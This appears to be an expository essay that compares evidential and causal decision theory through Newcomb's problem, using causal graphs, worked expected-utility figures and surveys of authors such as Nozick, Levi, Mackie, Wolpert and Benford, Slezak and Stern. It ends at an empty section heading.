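# Comparing decision theories: does it take a causal model of how the agent came to decide as it does?

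## What is being compared when decision theories are compared?

A decision theory is a rule for telling which of an agent's available options is rational, given what the agent believes and wants. Most decision theorists broadly agree that the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values ("utilities") of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use, and much of the argument relies on thought experiments. An author describes a situation, works out how followers of each theory would fare, and ranks the theories by the result.

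Even ordinary decisions require choosing the right probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who mistakenly reasons that it is better not to study for an exam, because studying is wasted effort whether the student is going to pass or fail. The reasoning fails because studying raises the chance of passing, so the expected utility calculation needs a separate probability of passing for each option. Suppose a pass is worth 100, the effort of studying lowers utility by 10, and the chance of passing is 90% with study and 50% without. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, against 50 for not studying. The calculation for studying uses the probability of passing *if* the student studies, and in this case there is no need to specify what sort of "if" that is.

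### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which choice is best depends on the kind of "if" used to evaluate the options. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

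| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Retellings have since changed some details. In Nozick's 1974 restatement, published in Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the predictor has an excellent record but no stated accuracy percentage, and the first box is not described as transparent. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) is one of many texts that make the box transparent. The 99% figure used here comes from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt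 and Belardinelli, 2023).

Nozick's two principles conflict. The principle of expected utility implies that the agent should take only the opaque box, since a one-boxer will almost certainly find the million and a two-boxer almost certainly won't. The principle of dominance implies that the agent should take both boxes, because the opaque box is already full or empty, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

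Of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers about the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Five proposed cheating, and the other 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

### Two sums for the same choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It ranks each act *a* by

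E[U | A = a]

where U is the payoff, A is the act, and the bar means "given that", as in ordinary conditional probability. An overall success rate of 99% could in principle hide a predictor who does much better with one kind of agent than with the other, so assume that the 99% holds among one-boxers and among two-boxers alike. Count each dollar as one unit of utility. Then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
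- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a wide margin, and it would still favour one box if the predictor were much less accurate. If the accuracy is *p*, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *p* × 1,000,000 exceeds *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is above 0.5005. Many of Nozick's correspondents found this cutoff and thought it solved the problem.

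Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. It ranks acts by

E[U | do(A = a)]

where "do" marks that something outside the situation sets the act, while everything the act does not cause stays as it was. The agent's choice cannot reach back and alter what the predictor did. The probability that the opaque box is full is therefore the same number, *q*, in both sums:

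- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes win by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

CDT and EDT differ over the value of the act that the agent is nearly sure it won't perform. An agent who is nearly sure that it will two-box should think the opaque box is probably empty, with *q* at about 0.01. Both theories then value two-boxing at $11,000, but one-boxing is worth $10,000 on CDT and $990,000 on EDT. For an agent who is nearly sure to one-box, both theories value one-boxing at $990,000, but two-boxing is worth $991,000 on CDT and $11,000 on EDT. Followers of the two theories can therefore agree about how much an agent will take home while disagreeing about how much it would have taken home had it chosen otherwise.

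Nozick justified setting aside evidence as strong as the predictor's record with a case that has a similar pattern of probabilities and, in his view, an obvious answer. A person knows that one of two men is his father. One died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards the scholarly life. The other had neither the disease nor the gene. The person is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has it. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to make an early death less likely. Who his father is was settled long ago, and playing baseball can't change it. Nozick concluded that a correlation between act and state is not enough to overrule dominance, and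 that the act has to influence the state.

This is a good argument against following correlations everywhere but, as Nozick saw, a weaker one about Newcomb's problem. Whatever makes one case hard and a similar one easy may also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from the easy case has to explain why the other looks harder. Nozick also granted that the disease case may seem to lack the self-reference in Newcomb's problem, since nobody in the disease case is predicting how the person will reason.

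The "do" formula is one way of writing CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the sum should use the probability of a conditional, such as *if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would have been one box*. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978 and distinguished an act's "value", meaning how good it is as news, from its "utility", meaning how well it brings about what the agent wants. Lewis's 1981 version averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. In Newcomb's problem, all of these versions lead to taking both boxes.

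### Common causes and interventions

Causal graphs make "influence" precise enough to calculate with. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables.

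A health example from Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* shows what the arrows are for. People who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often. The substance may protect them. Or people who care about their health may be more likely both to take the substance and to exercise, and the exercise protects them. On the second hypothesis, concern for health is a common cause that influences both whether people take the substance and whether they fall ill, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. The graph then has an arrow from concern for health to each of them, and no arrow between them.

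Suppose half the population is health-minded. Of these people, 80% take the substance and 10% fall ill. Of everyone else, 20% take it and 30% fall ill. The substance itself has no effect on illness. Then 80% of the takers are health-minded, and the takers' rate of illness is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The rate among people who don't take it is 26%. Someone who learns that a stranger takes the substance would therefore be right to expect that stranger to be healthier than average.

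Suppose an experimenter now assigns the substance by tossing a coin. Each group is half health-minded and has an illness rate of 20%. The experimenter has intervened, which means setting a variable from outside the model. In the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves every other arrow and rule unchanged. Conditioning on taking the substance gives an illness rate of 14%, against 26% for not taking it, while intervening gives 20% either way. EDT uses the conditional probabilities, and CDT uses the interventional ones.

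Newcomb's problem has a graph of the same shape, if the agent comes to the boxes with some predisposition to take one or two, and the predictor has picked up on it. Both Schwarz and MacDermott and colleagues draw it this way:

```
             predisposition
              /          \
             v            v
          choice      prediction
              \          /
               v        v
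                 payoff
```

No arrow joins choice and prediction. They go together because the predisposition lies behind both.

The EDT and CDT expected values can be calculated from this graph once it has numbers. Suppose that a share *r* of agents are predisposed to one-box, that every agent acts on its predisposition, and that the predictor misreads 1% of each kind. The chance that the opaque box is full is then 0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*), or 0.01 + 0.98*r*. Conditioning on one-boxing reveals the agent's predisposition, so the chance of a full box becomes 99%. Intervening cuts the arrow from predisposition to choice, so the act no longer carries information about the predisposition, and the chance stays at 0.01 + 0.98*r*. If *r* is one half, the CDT expected values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. The EDT expected values are $990,000 and $11,000 for any *r* between 0 and 1.

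The two sums also require different evidence. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one can estimate the EDT figures just by watching similar agents play and recording what they chose and won. Estimating the CDT figures requires something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

### Act, policy, procedure, theory

Writers on Newcomb's problem often use shorthand such as "CDT two-boxes" or "EDT walks away with a million", although agents, not theories, take boxes and receive money. The shorthand treats four different things as one, and the slip is hard to notice in Newcomb's problem because the four happen to match there.

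The *act* is what the agent does on the occasion, either taking one box or taking both. EDT and CDT, as written above, rank acts.

A *policy* is a function from what the agent might observe to what it would do. In the standard problem the agent learns nothing about the opaque box before choosing, so there is only one observation to respond to, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. This is no longer true if both boxes are transparent. The agent might then see a million or an empty box, and with two possible acts in each case there are four policies. One of them is to take a single box on seeing the million and both on seeing the empty box. An agent who carries out this policy performs only one act, but a predictor might well have responded to what the agent would have done in the other case. Functional decision theory and the "updateless" theories, two newer kinds of rival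 to EDT and CDT, evaluate something broader than the single act.

A *decision procedure* is the process in the agent that turns its beliefs, preferences and options into an act. Very different procedures can produce the same act. In Newcomb's problem, one agent takes only the opaque box after working through the EDT calculation, another because it always leaves small sums behind, and a third because a coin came up heads. A payoff table that lists only acts and predictions doesn't distinguish between these agents. But in Nozick's 1974 statement of the problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that someone will base the choice on a random event. The third agent can therefore make the same choice as the other two and get nothing, so the payoff depends on how the agent decides as well as on what it decides.

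A *decision theory*, finally, is a standard of rationality that classifies options as rational or irrational, even for agents who have never heard of it. Getting from a theory to a procedure takes a further step. The essay *coherent care* notes that in practice a single theory can inspire several procedures, but sets this complication aside for simplicity.

Someone who accepts a theory as the right standard can want agents to run a procedure that violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such position open to causal decision theorists. A person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor does well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction. Cultivating it is rational by CDT's standard, since it causes good results. The one-boxing that follows is still irrational by that standard, because by then the contents of the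 box no longer depend on anything the agent does. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts, one before the prediction and one after it. This causal decision theorist can therefore agree with a critic that agents with a two-boxing disposition have poor winnings. To fault the standard, the critic needs the further premise that a standard is at fault when agents who live up to it end up poorer, and that premise is disputed.

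### What made the agent a one-boxer?

Hardly any of the readers who favoured two boxes tried to explain where the one-boxers had gone wrong. William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, was an exception. As Nozick reports in Gardner, he objected that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when they should compare the two payoffs open to a single individual. Both comparisons are well defined, but they answer different questions, and "which theory does better?" could mean either.

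*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog essay, lists eight readings of the claim that one theory is better than another. On one reading, a miracle overrides the agent's makeup at the moment of choice, and two-boxing wins because the predictor could not have allowed for the miracle. On another, we compare actual agents who tend to choose as one theory or the other recommends, and one-boxing wins. Other readings move the imagined change back to when the agent's makeup was specified, or further back to the programmers who wrote its code. The essay concludes that there is probably no fact of the matter about which theory is best. The list seems too little to support that conclusion, since some readings may capture what people want from a theory of rational choice better than others. It does show that anyone who ranks theories by their results has to say what is supposed to differ between the cases.

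Newcomb's story gives little help with that. It fixes the contents of the boxes, the rule for filling them and the predictor's record, but not the origin of the agent's predisposition, which has no arrow leading into it in the graph above. An agent might be a one-boxer because of its upbringing, because it read Nozick last year and made up its mind, because a designer who had heard about the predictor built it that way, or by accident. Each of the two sums favours the same act in all these cases, because neither ranking depends on *r*, the share of one-boxers, or on how that share came about.

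A ranking of decision theories by how well their followers do may depend on how those followers came to decide as they do. Such a ranking requires either imagining the same agent following different theories or comparing two agents who already differ. In Newcomb's problem, a difference that arises before the prediction can affect whether the box contains the million. If it arises afterwards, the contents are already fixed, and the choice affects only whether the agent gets an extra $1,000. Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* applied similar reasoning to themselves. They would take one box if the predictor was going to make the forecast after they had started thinking about the problem, and both if the forecast had been made earlier. The usual version of the problem leaves out this timing and everything else about how the agent came to decide as it does, so it is unclear whether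 anyone can rank the theories without adding those details.

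## Does the wording of Newcomb's problem fix a single causal structure?

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem includes the predictor's record of success but not how the predictor achieves it. Several writers have argued that the dispute persists because one-boxers and two-boxers fill this gap differently. These writers disagree about whether the missing detail is another probability or a causal mechanism.

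### Accuracy in two directions

Isaac Levi argued in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975), and again in a 1982 note, that Newcomb's problem is perplexing because the story leaves some conditions unstated. Craig sets out the later version of the argument, which is about probabilities, in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987).

A predictor can be reliable in the sense that most of its forecasts come true. The people it expects to take one box usually take one, and the people it expects to take both usually take both. But the EDT figures of $990,000 and $11,000 assume that the predictor had correctly forecast the choices of most people who take one box, and of most people who take both. A predictor whose forecasts nearly always come true may still have misjudged most of the one-boxers. Suppose ten million people have played, and the predictor forecast one-boxing for only 100 of them:

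| | Forecast one box | Forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 99 | 99,999 |
| Took both | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Forecasts of one-boxing and of two-boxing each came true 99% of the time, but only 99 of the 100,098 one-boxers found the million. The expected payoff under EDT is therefore about $989 for taking one box and about $1,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking both. The example has to be extreme because EDT recommends one box whenever a one-boxer's chance of finding the million exceeds a two-boxer's by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

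Terence Horgan, a one-boxer whom Levi had criticised, conceded the logical point and responded by stipulating that in Newcomb's problem, as he uses the name, almost everyone who took one box got $1,000,000, almost everyone who took both got $1,000, and the agent knows this. Craig thinks Nozick's original telling already included these facts, since in it the earlier one-boxers got the million and the "shrewdies" who took both ended up with $1,000.

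Richmond Campbell objected that anyone who adds so much to the problem is relying on a decision principle and can no longer use the problem to test that principle. His objection seems wrong about these additions, because they are frequencies, and committed two-boxers such as David Lewis can accept them all and still take both boxes. So Levi found a real gap in the problem, but one more sentence can fill it without mentioning causes.

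### Mackie's causal hypotheses

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) asks what could explain the predictor's record of correct predictions. Following Mackie, the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* goes through ten hypotheses about what explains it.

In three of the possible causal structures, taking both boxes causes the agent to lose the large prize. The seer might always put the money in and then remove it through a hidden trapdoor if the agent takes both boxes. The choice might affect the earlier prediction by backward causation. Or the game might run for many rounds, with the seer learning from each round how to fill the box in the next. In all three cases, one-boxing is plainly reasonable, and CDT recommends it except in the last round of a repeated game.

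In some cases, the agent's character matters more than the act. If the seer reads character infallibly and the agent can still shape its own, the agent should become a one-boxer. If the seer is easy to fool, Mackie advises the agent to pass for a one-boxer and take both boxes at the last minute. In other cases, the agent has nothing left to decide, because the seer is a hypnotist who makes people choose in line with what is already in the box, or has a psychological theory so exact that the agent's character determines the choice before any advice can help.

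The remaining hypotheses are that the seer has been lucky, or that it uses either hypnosis that people occasionally break or a psychological theory that they occasionally defy. Taking both boxes is reasonable in these cases, though if the hypnosis or the theory is any good, people will find it harder when the money is in the opaque box.

Mackie concluded that the situation, on its intended interpretation, "simply cannot occur". The blogger thiagovscoelho quotes this in a 2025 post defending the same view. The list of hypotheses suggests why Mackie thought so. The paradox seems to require a choice that is still open, a forecast that reliably matches it, and no influence of the choice on the forecast. Each hypothesis lacks at least one of these.

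This argument is more convincing for an infallible seer than for one who is right 99% of the time. A psychologist who is usually right about people is a possible predictor. EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%, so EDT and CDT can already conflict over such a psychologist. Recommending both boxes in that case sides with CDT but doesn't show that the conflict can't arise.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

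Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. (Benford had written several papers with Newcomb, who would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.) Their argument needs only two variables, the agent's choice *y* and the prediction *g*. The joint distribution P(*y*, *g*) gives the probability of each of the four combinations of choice and prediction. Probability theory allows two ways of factorising it:

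P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

The one-boxer in their paper, whom they call Fearful, reasons with the first formula. The predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), the chance of each forecast given each choice, and the agent sets P(*y*). If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who takes one box with probability *t* expects

*t* × $990,000 + (1 − *t*) × $11,000

which is highest when *t* = 1.

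The two-boxer, whom they call Realist, reasons with the second formula. The predictor has already made its forecast and the agent doesn't know what it is. Realist infers that the agent can set a single probability of one-boxing that holds whatever the forecast was, so that P(*y* | *g*) is just P(*y*), while the predictor sets P(*g*). If *q* is the chance of a one-box forecast, the agent expects

*q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000

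which is highest when *t* = 0, whatever *q* is.

Wolpert and Benford then show that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor has the same accuracy α, above one half, for both choices, and the agent sets *t* somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing must be the same under both forecasts:

α(1 − *t*) / [(1 − α)*t*] = (1 − α)(1 − *t*) / [α*t*]

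This reduces to α² = (1 − α)², so α would have to be exactly one half. If the agent could make its choice independent of the forecast, for example by tossing a fair coin that nobody can foresee, the predictor could do no better than guess. The only exception is an agent who is certain to take one box or certain to take both, since a choice that never varies can't be correlated with anything.

Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed, and that it has a unique answer once the game is specified. They attribute the conflict to the difference between the two factorisations, but any joint distribution can be factorised either way. The conflict comes from Realist's assumption that the choice and the forecast are independent. Independence is symmetric, so if learning the forecast would tell an onlooker nothing about the choice, learning the choice would tell the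 onlooker nothing about the forecast. An accurate predictor makes the choice informative about the forecast, which rules out Realist's assumption. This is enough to prove the incompatibility, but the story would still have to specify why the choice and the forecast are correlated, which is a causal matter that neither formula expresses.

A two-boxer doesn't need Realist's assumption, because CDT still favours taking both boxes in the predisposition graph, where choice and prediction are strongly dependent. Wolpert and Benford leave this graph out because they consider only graphs with two variables, where dependence requires an arrow between them. The graph's causal structure is completely specified, yet EDT and CDT still recommend different choices, so specifying the causes does not by itself dissolve the problem.

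Wolpert and Benford's analysis also contains no time variable. They point out that it still holds if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor watches the agent choose. Fearful then worries about being seen, and Realist assumes that the agent can hide its choice completely. This version makes the two assumptions easier to see, as Wolpert and Benford intend, but it also means that their formulas are the same whether the predictor watches the agent choose or scanned the agent's brain the day before. CDT favours taking one box in the first case and both in the second.

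### Six kinds of predictor

The table gives a graph for each of six possible mechanisms. In each case, the predictor is 99% accurate among one-boxers and among two-boxers, and the agent knows what kind of predictor it faces. Every graph also has arrows from the choice and the contents to the payoff, and every graph except the trapdoor one has an arrow from the prediction to the contents.

| How the predictor succeeds | Graph | CDT | EDT |
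|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery with a trapdoor | choice → contents | One box | One box |
| Backward causation | choice → earlier prediction | One box | One box |
| Statistical profile | background → profile → prediction; background → choice | Both | One box if the agent doesn't know its profile, otherwise both |
| Inherited trait | gene → prediction; gene → inclination → choice | Both | One box, unless the agent can tell which gene it has |
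| Brain scan | brain state → prediction; brain state → deliberation → choice | Both | One box, unless the agent knows what the scan showed |
| Simulation | agent's makeup → simulated choice → prediction; agent's makeup → choice | Both, unless the agent might be the simulation | One box |

With the statistical profile, EDT's advice can change while the predictor's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the predictor looks only at whether people studied economics, which half of them did. Of the economists, 99% take both boxes, and of everyone else, 99% take one. The predictor forecasts accordingly and is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. For someone who doesn't know what the predictor looks at and can't tell which group they belong to, EDT gives the usual figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. But someone who knows the method and knows that they never studied economics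 can be sure that the million is in the box. For them, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000, so EDT favours taking both.

The debate over smoking raises a similar point about inherited traits. The statistician R. A. Fisher supposed that some innate factor causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. According to the "tickle defence", which thiagovscoelho endorses, such a factor would make people smoke by making them want to. People who already feel the urge learn nothing more about the factor by smoking, so EDT gives them no reason not to smoke.

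José Luis Bermúdez argues that the defence always works, because nobody can face the decision without knowing their own preferences. Arif Ahmed, following Lewis, replies that people's motives may be partly unconscious. The defence is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers and two-boxers may want money equally. The gene would then have to affect how they reason, and an agent might not discover that until it has finished reasoning.

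If the predictor runs a conscious and detailed enough simulation of the agent, the agent may be unsure whether it is the simulation or the original. The simulation's choice determines what goes into the opaque box. Suppose the agent gives probability *s* to being the simulation, and cares only about what the original wins. One-boxing then causes an expected gain of *s* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing causes an expected gain of (1 − *s*) × $1,000, so CDT favours one-boxing when *s* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Functional decision theory's recommendation depends on whether the predictor computes the same function as the agent, which a simulation might do and a gene test does not.

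### How much does Nozick's telling rule out?

In the 1974 statement of the problem that Gardner published, the Being finishes setting up the boxes before the agent chooses. Nozick suggests imagining the Being as God or as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states. The graduate student would need neither backward causation nor a trapdoor for changing the boxes' contents after the agent chooses.

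Craig reports that Nozick granted that if the predictor sees the future, there is no puzzle and the agent should take one box. Craig thinks God's foreknowledge is like this. On his view, the choice makes God's belief true without causing it, and God would have believed something else had the agent chosen otherwise. Nozick's two suggestions therefore don't obviously share a causal structure.

If the predictor is the graduate student, a two-boxer can reply that CDT requires no further detail about the mechanism, because it is enough that the choice has no effect on the prediction. Lewis thought all sides agreed that this independence is what matters, and that it makes no difference whether the prediction comes first. The reply seems right. CDT gives the same advice whether the predictor uses a profile, a gene test or a brain scan, provided that CDT may treat the agent's choice as an intervention.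 Wolpert and Benford lend the reply some support by noting that the choice influences the prediction in Fearful's game, which clashes with Newcomb's stipulation that the predictor moves first. So Newcomb's story fits Fearful's game less well than it fits their other game.

However, CDT works with what the agent believes about causes, and a long run of correct predictions might shake those beliefs. Phyllis McKay's version of this point, as Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb’s Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, describes it, is that anyone facing such a predictor might start to suspect cleverly arranged cheating. Suppose the agent gives probability *b* to some trick or backward influence that makes the contents match its choice 99% of the time. One-boxing beats two-boxing on the CDT calculation by

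*b* × $979,000 − (1 − *b*) × $1,000

which is positive once *b* is above about 0.1%. To get CDT's usual advice, the agent has to be at least 99.9% sure that its choice makes no difference to the contents.

*"Click!" Bait for Causalists* traces the idea that Newcomb problems may involve unusual causal relations back to Nozick. Some of Gardner's readers thought that a real predictor of this kind might force people to reconsider backward causation. Newcomb challenged them with a version in which the predictor writes down a number, choosing a prime if it forecasts one-boxing, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. Surely no choice can make a number prime, but Nozick answered that a believer in backward causation need only say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote.

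A more general objection to backward causation is Max Black's "bilking argument" of 1956, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*. Once the supposed effect has happened, someone could in principle step in and prevent the supposed cause. In Newcomb's problem, a bystander who saw the million in the box could force the agent to take both boxes. Philosophers still disagree about whether the objection works. An author who wants to avoid the dispute can stipulate that the agent is certain there is no backward influence.

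One-boxers have a similar reply, that EDT needs only the predictor's accuracy. This is true if "accuracy" means the chance of a correct forecast given each choice *and everything else the agent knows*. An accuracy rate for the whole population is not enough, as the economics example shows, and neither is the agent's near certainty that the forecast will be right. Someone who knows they didn't study economics can be 99% sure the forecast will be right just because they are 99% sure they will take one box, yet expect it to be wrong if they take both. But if an author stipulates that the 99% holds for each choice, given all that the agent knows, EDT favours one box whatever the mechanism.

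According to thiagovscoelho, no agent could rationally believe this stipulation, because confidence that the act will match the forecast, independent of any view about what the act will be, would have to be based on a mechanism linking the two. If the mechanism bypasses deliberation, the agent has no decision to make, and if deliberation can still determine the act, the agent can't know in advance that the act will match. This argument doesn't account for predictors who forecast the deliberation itself. A good scan or simulation could be right 99% of the time about people who consider the payoffs carefully and act on their conclusions.

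### Slezak's objection to common causes

Slezak thinks it is a mistake to look for a plausible mechanism at all. Ellery Eells had argued that any plausible account of successful prediction would involve a common cause. Simon Burgess developed this idea with a brain scan, in which the agent's brain state at the time of the scan leads to both the prediction and the decision. Burgess advises committing to one box before the scan, while this can still affect the prediction. He advises anyone who has not committed by then to take both boxes.

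In Slezak's view this answers a different, easier question. Most people agree that smoking would be reasonable if a gene alone caused the cancer, so treating Newcomb's problem the same way "stacks the deck" for taking both boxes. The predictor's success is supposed to be mysterious, like time travel in science fiction, and readers aren't entitled to explain it away. Slezak also objects to separating the scanned brain state from the decision, because a reliable predictor would anticipate any change of mind after the scan. On this view, the only relevant brain state is the decision itself, which can't have caused an earlier prediction.

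The last step doesn't follow. An earlier brain state can make a decision 99% likely without being that decision, just as a regular customer's habits let a waiter guess the order before the customer has looked at the menu. Even if the earlier state made the decision certain, the state and the decision would still be two events, one causing the other.

Slezak's argument about the medical cases is stronger. A gene that causes cancer does so regardless of how the person reasons about it, whereas the predictor is supposed to anticipate the agent's reasoning, including any last-minute tricks. Both cases may have a common cause, but it has to work through deliberation only in Newcomb's problem. So an intuition about smoking may not apply to the choice of boxes.

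Slezak himself thinks neither choice is right, because the problem is paradoxical. An agent working out what to do has to consider the predictor's forecast of that very deliberation, so it is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against itself. Slezak (2006), in *Demons, Deceivers And Liars*, lists several others who hold this "no-box" view, though its proponents disagree about what is wrong with the problem. Maitzen and Wilson argue that a regress leaves even the set-up undetermined, however reliable the predictor is. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, denies that the difficulty is a lack of information and holds that a precise specification reveals the source of the perplexity.

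It is hard to argue that Newcomb's problem is outright inconsistent when the predictor is fallible. The economics example gives a probability to every combination of background, forecast and choice without contradiction. It leaves open whether an agent can reason coherently about a forecast of its own reasoning, but that is a problem about the agent rather than the causal structure.

### What the replies leave unspecified

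Suppose an author accepts all the repairs, so that the predictor fills the box first and the agent is certain that it is not a simulation and that its choice can't affect the contents. The forecast has a 99% chance of being right given either choice and everything the agent knows. CDT then favours taking both boxes and EDT favours taking only one, even without further detail about how the predictor works.

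The story still leaves out what the predictor examined, when it did so, what made the agent the way it was, and which changes in the agent would have changed the forecast. Suppose an agent follows EDT and takes one box. One predictor looks at whether the agent studied economics, though the agent doesn't know that this is the test, or whether it studied economics. Another scans how the agent reasons. Both predictors fit the repaired story, and if both correctly forecast one-boxing, the agent wins $1,000,000 either way.

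If the agent had switched to CDT the week before the prediction, with the rest of its past unchanged, the predictor who looks at education would still have put the million in the box, and the agent would have left with $1,001,000. The predictor who scans reasoning would almost certainly have left the box empty, and the agent would have got $1,000.

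## Can a choice that has causes be treated as an intervention?

Scanning an agent's reasoning can reveal what it will do only because the reasoning leads to the choice. CDT's "do" formula deletes that connection before calculating each act's value. In the health example, the experimenter's coin toss justified the deletion because it determined who took the substance. The agent at the boxes instead chooses by deliberating, and its deliberation has causes, some of which the predictor has learned about. CDT therefore needs a reason for calculating as if something outside the agent's reasoning set the choice.

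### Meek and Glymour's proposal

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that causal and evidential decision theorists share a standard of rationality but disagree about what happens when someone decides. The causal decision theorist thinks that "an intervention occurs" (Meek and Glymour, quoted in Stern 2016, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*), and the evidential decision theorist thinks that none does. On this view, both should weigh outcomes by ordinary conditional probabilities, but they condition on different events.

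We can add a variable to the predisposition graph with an arrow from it to the choice and no arrows leading into it. It has three settings: make the agent take one box, make it take both, or leave the choice to the predisposition. Causal graphs normally obey the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. The new variable has no causes in the graph and does not affect the prediction, so the two are independent. If half of all agents are predisposed to one-box, learning that an agent took one box makes a full box 99% likely, but learning that the new variable *made* it take one box leaves the chance at 50%. The same formula therefore gives CDT's figures of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing if the agent regards its decision as a setting of this variable, and EDT's $990,000 and $11,000 if it regards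 its decision as an ordinary event in the graph.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the "do" notation, holds that people making decisions should always think of themselves as intervening. According to Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Pearl considers this common sense and avoids the name "causal decision theory" so as not to suggest that a non-causal theory could guide decisions. In 2016, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock defended a more modest role for causal models. Stern says Hitchcock wants people to use the models to state what they assume about the causes in a problem and which question they are asking.

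Meek and Glymour's proposal would turn a dispute about rationality into a question about causes. Stern argues in a 2016 doctoral dissertation that the answer differs from case to case. On this view, an agent may regard its decision as an intervention only if the intention it forms by deliberating is a cause of its act that the graph leaves out and that is independent of the act's other causes.

Stern describes three predictors that rule out treating the agent's decision as an intervention. The first could not be wrong in any possible case, so the act can't have an outside cause, because such a cause would sometimes make the act differ from the prediction. The second has a 95% chance of being right about each individual act, and no hidden factor explains its errors. The third is also right 95% of the time, but errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The act may then have an outside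 cause, but that cause isn't the agent's intention. So a predictor's mistakes are not enough to make the agent's decision an intervention. Stern thinks the agent should follow EDT and take one box in all three cases. With either fallible predictor, the expected payoff is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking two.

An agent may also be unsure. Stern imagines 100 people facing a 95% accurate predictor, ten of whom have free will of a kind that earlier causes don't determine. Nobody knows who the ten are, so each player should be 10% confident of intervening. A natural rule is to average the two sums, giving weight *c* to the possibility that the decision is an intervention. Two-boxing then wins if

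*c* × $1,000 > (1 − *c*) × $899,000

which requires *c* to be above 899/900, or about 99.9%. Someone who accepts Meek and Glymour's account of the dispute, and has even slight doubts about intervening, should therefore take one box.

Stern rejects the simple average because a choice can be an intervention with respect to one variable but not another. In Stern's example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but she knows that it has no influence on her costume plans. An obsession with Halloween also leads people to make their skin yellowish, and it gets them ostracised at school. Moriah can't rule out that she has this obsession and that it is shaping her intention. Because of that uncertainty, the simple average would wrongly count fatigue as a reason against the costume. Stern's revised rule adds her intention to the graph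 as a separate variable and considers each hypothesis about what causes it. Her choice is then an intervention with respect to iron deficiency, but possibly not with respect to the obsession. In the box case, the relevant question is whether the things that shape the agent's intention also shape the prediction.

### Robots and muscle noise

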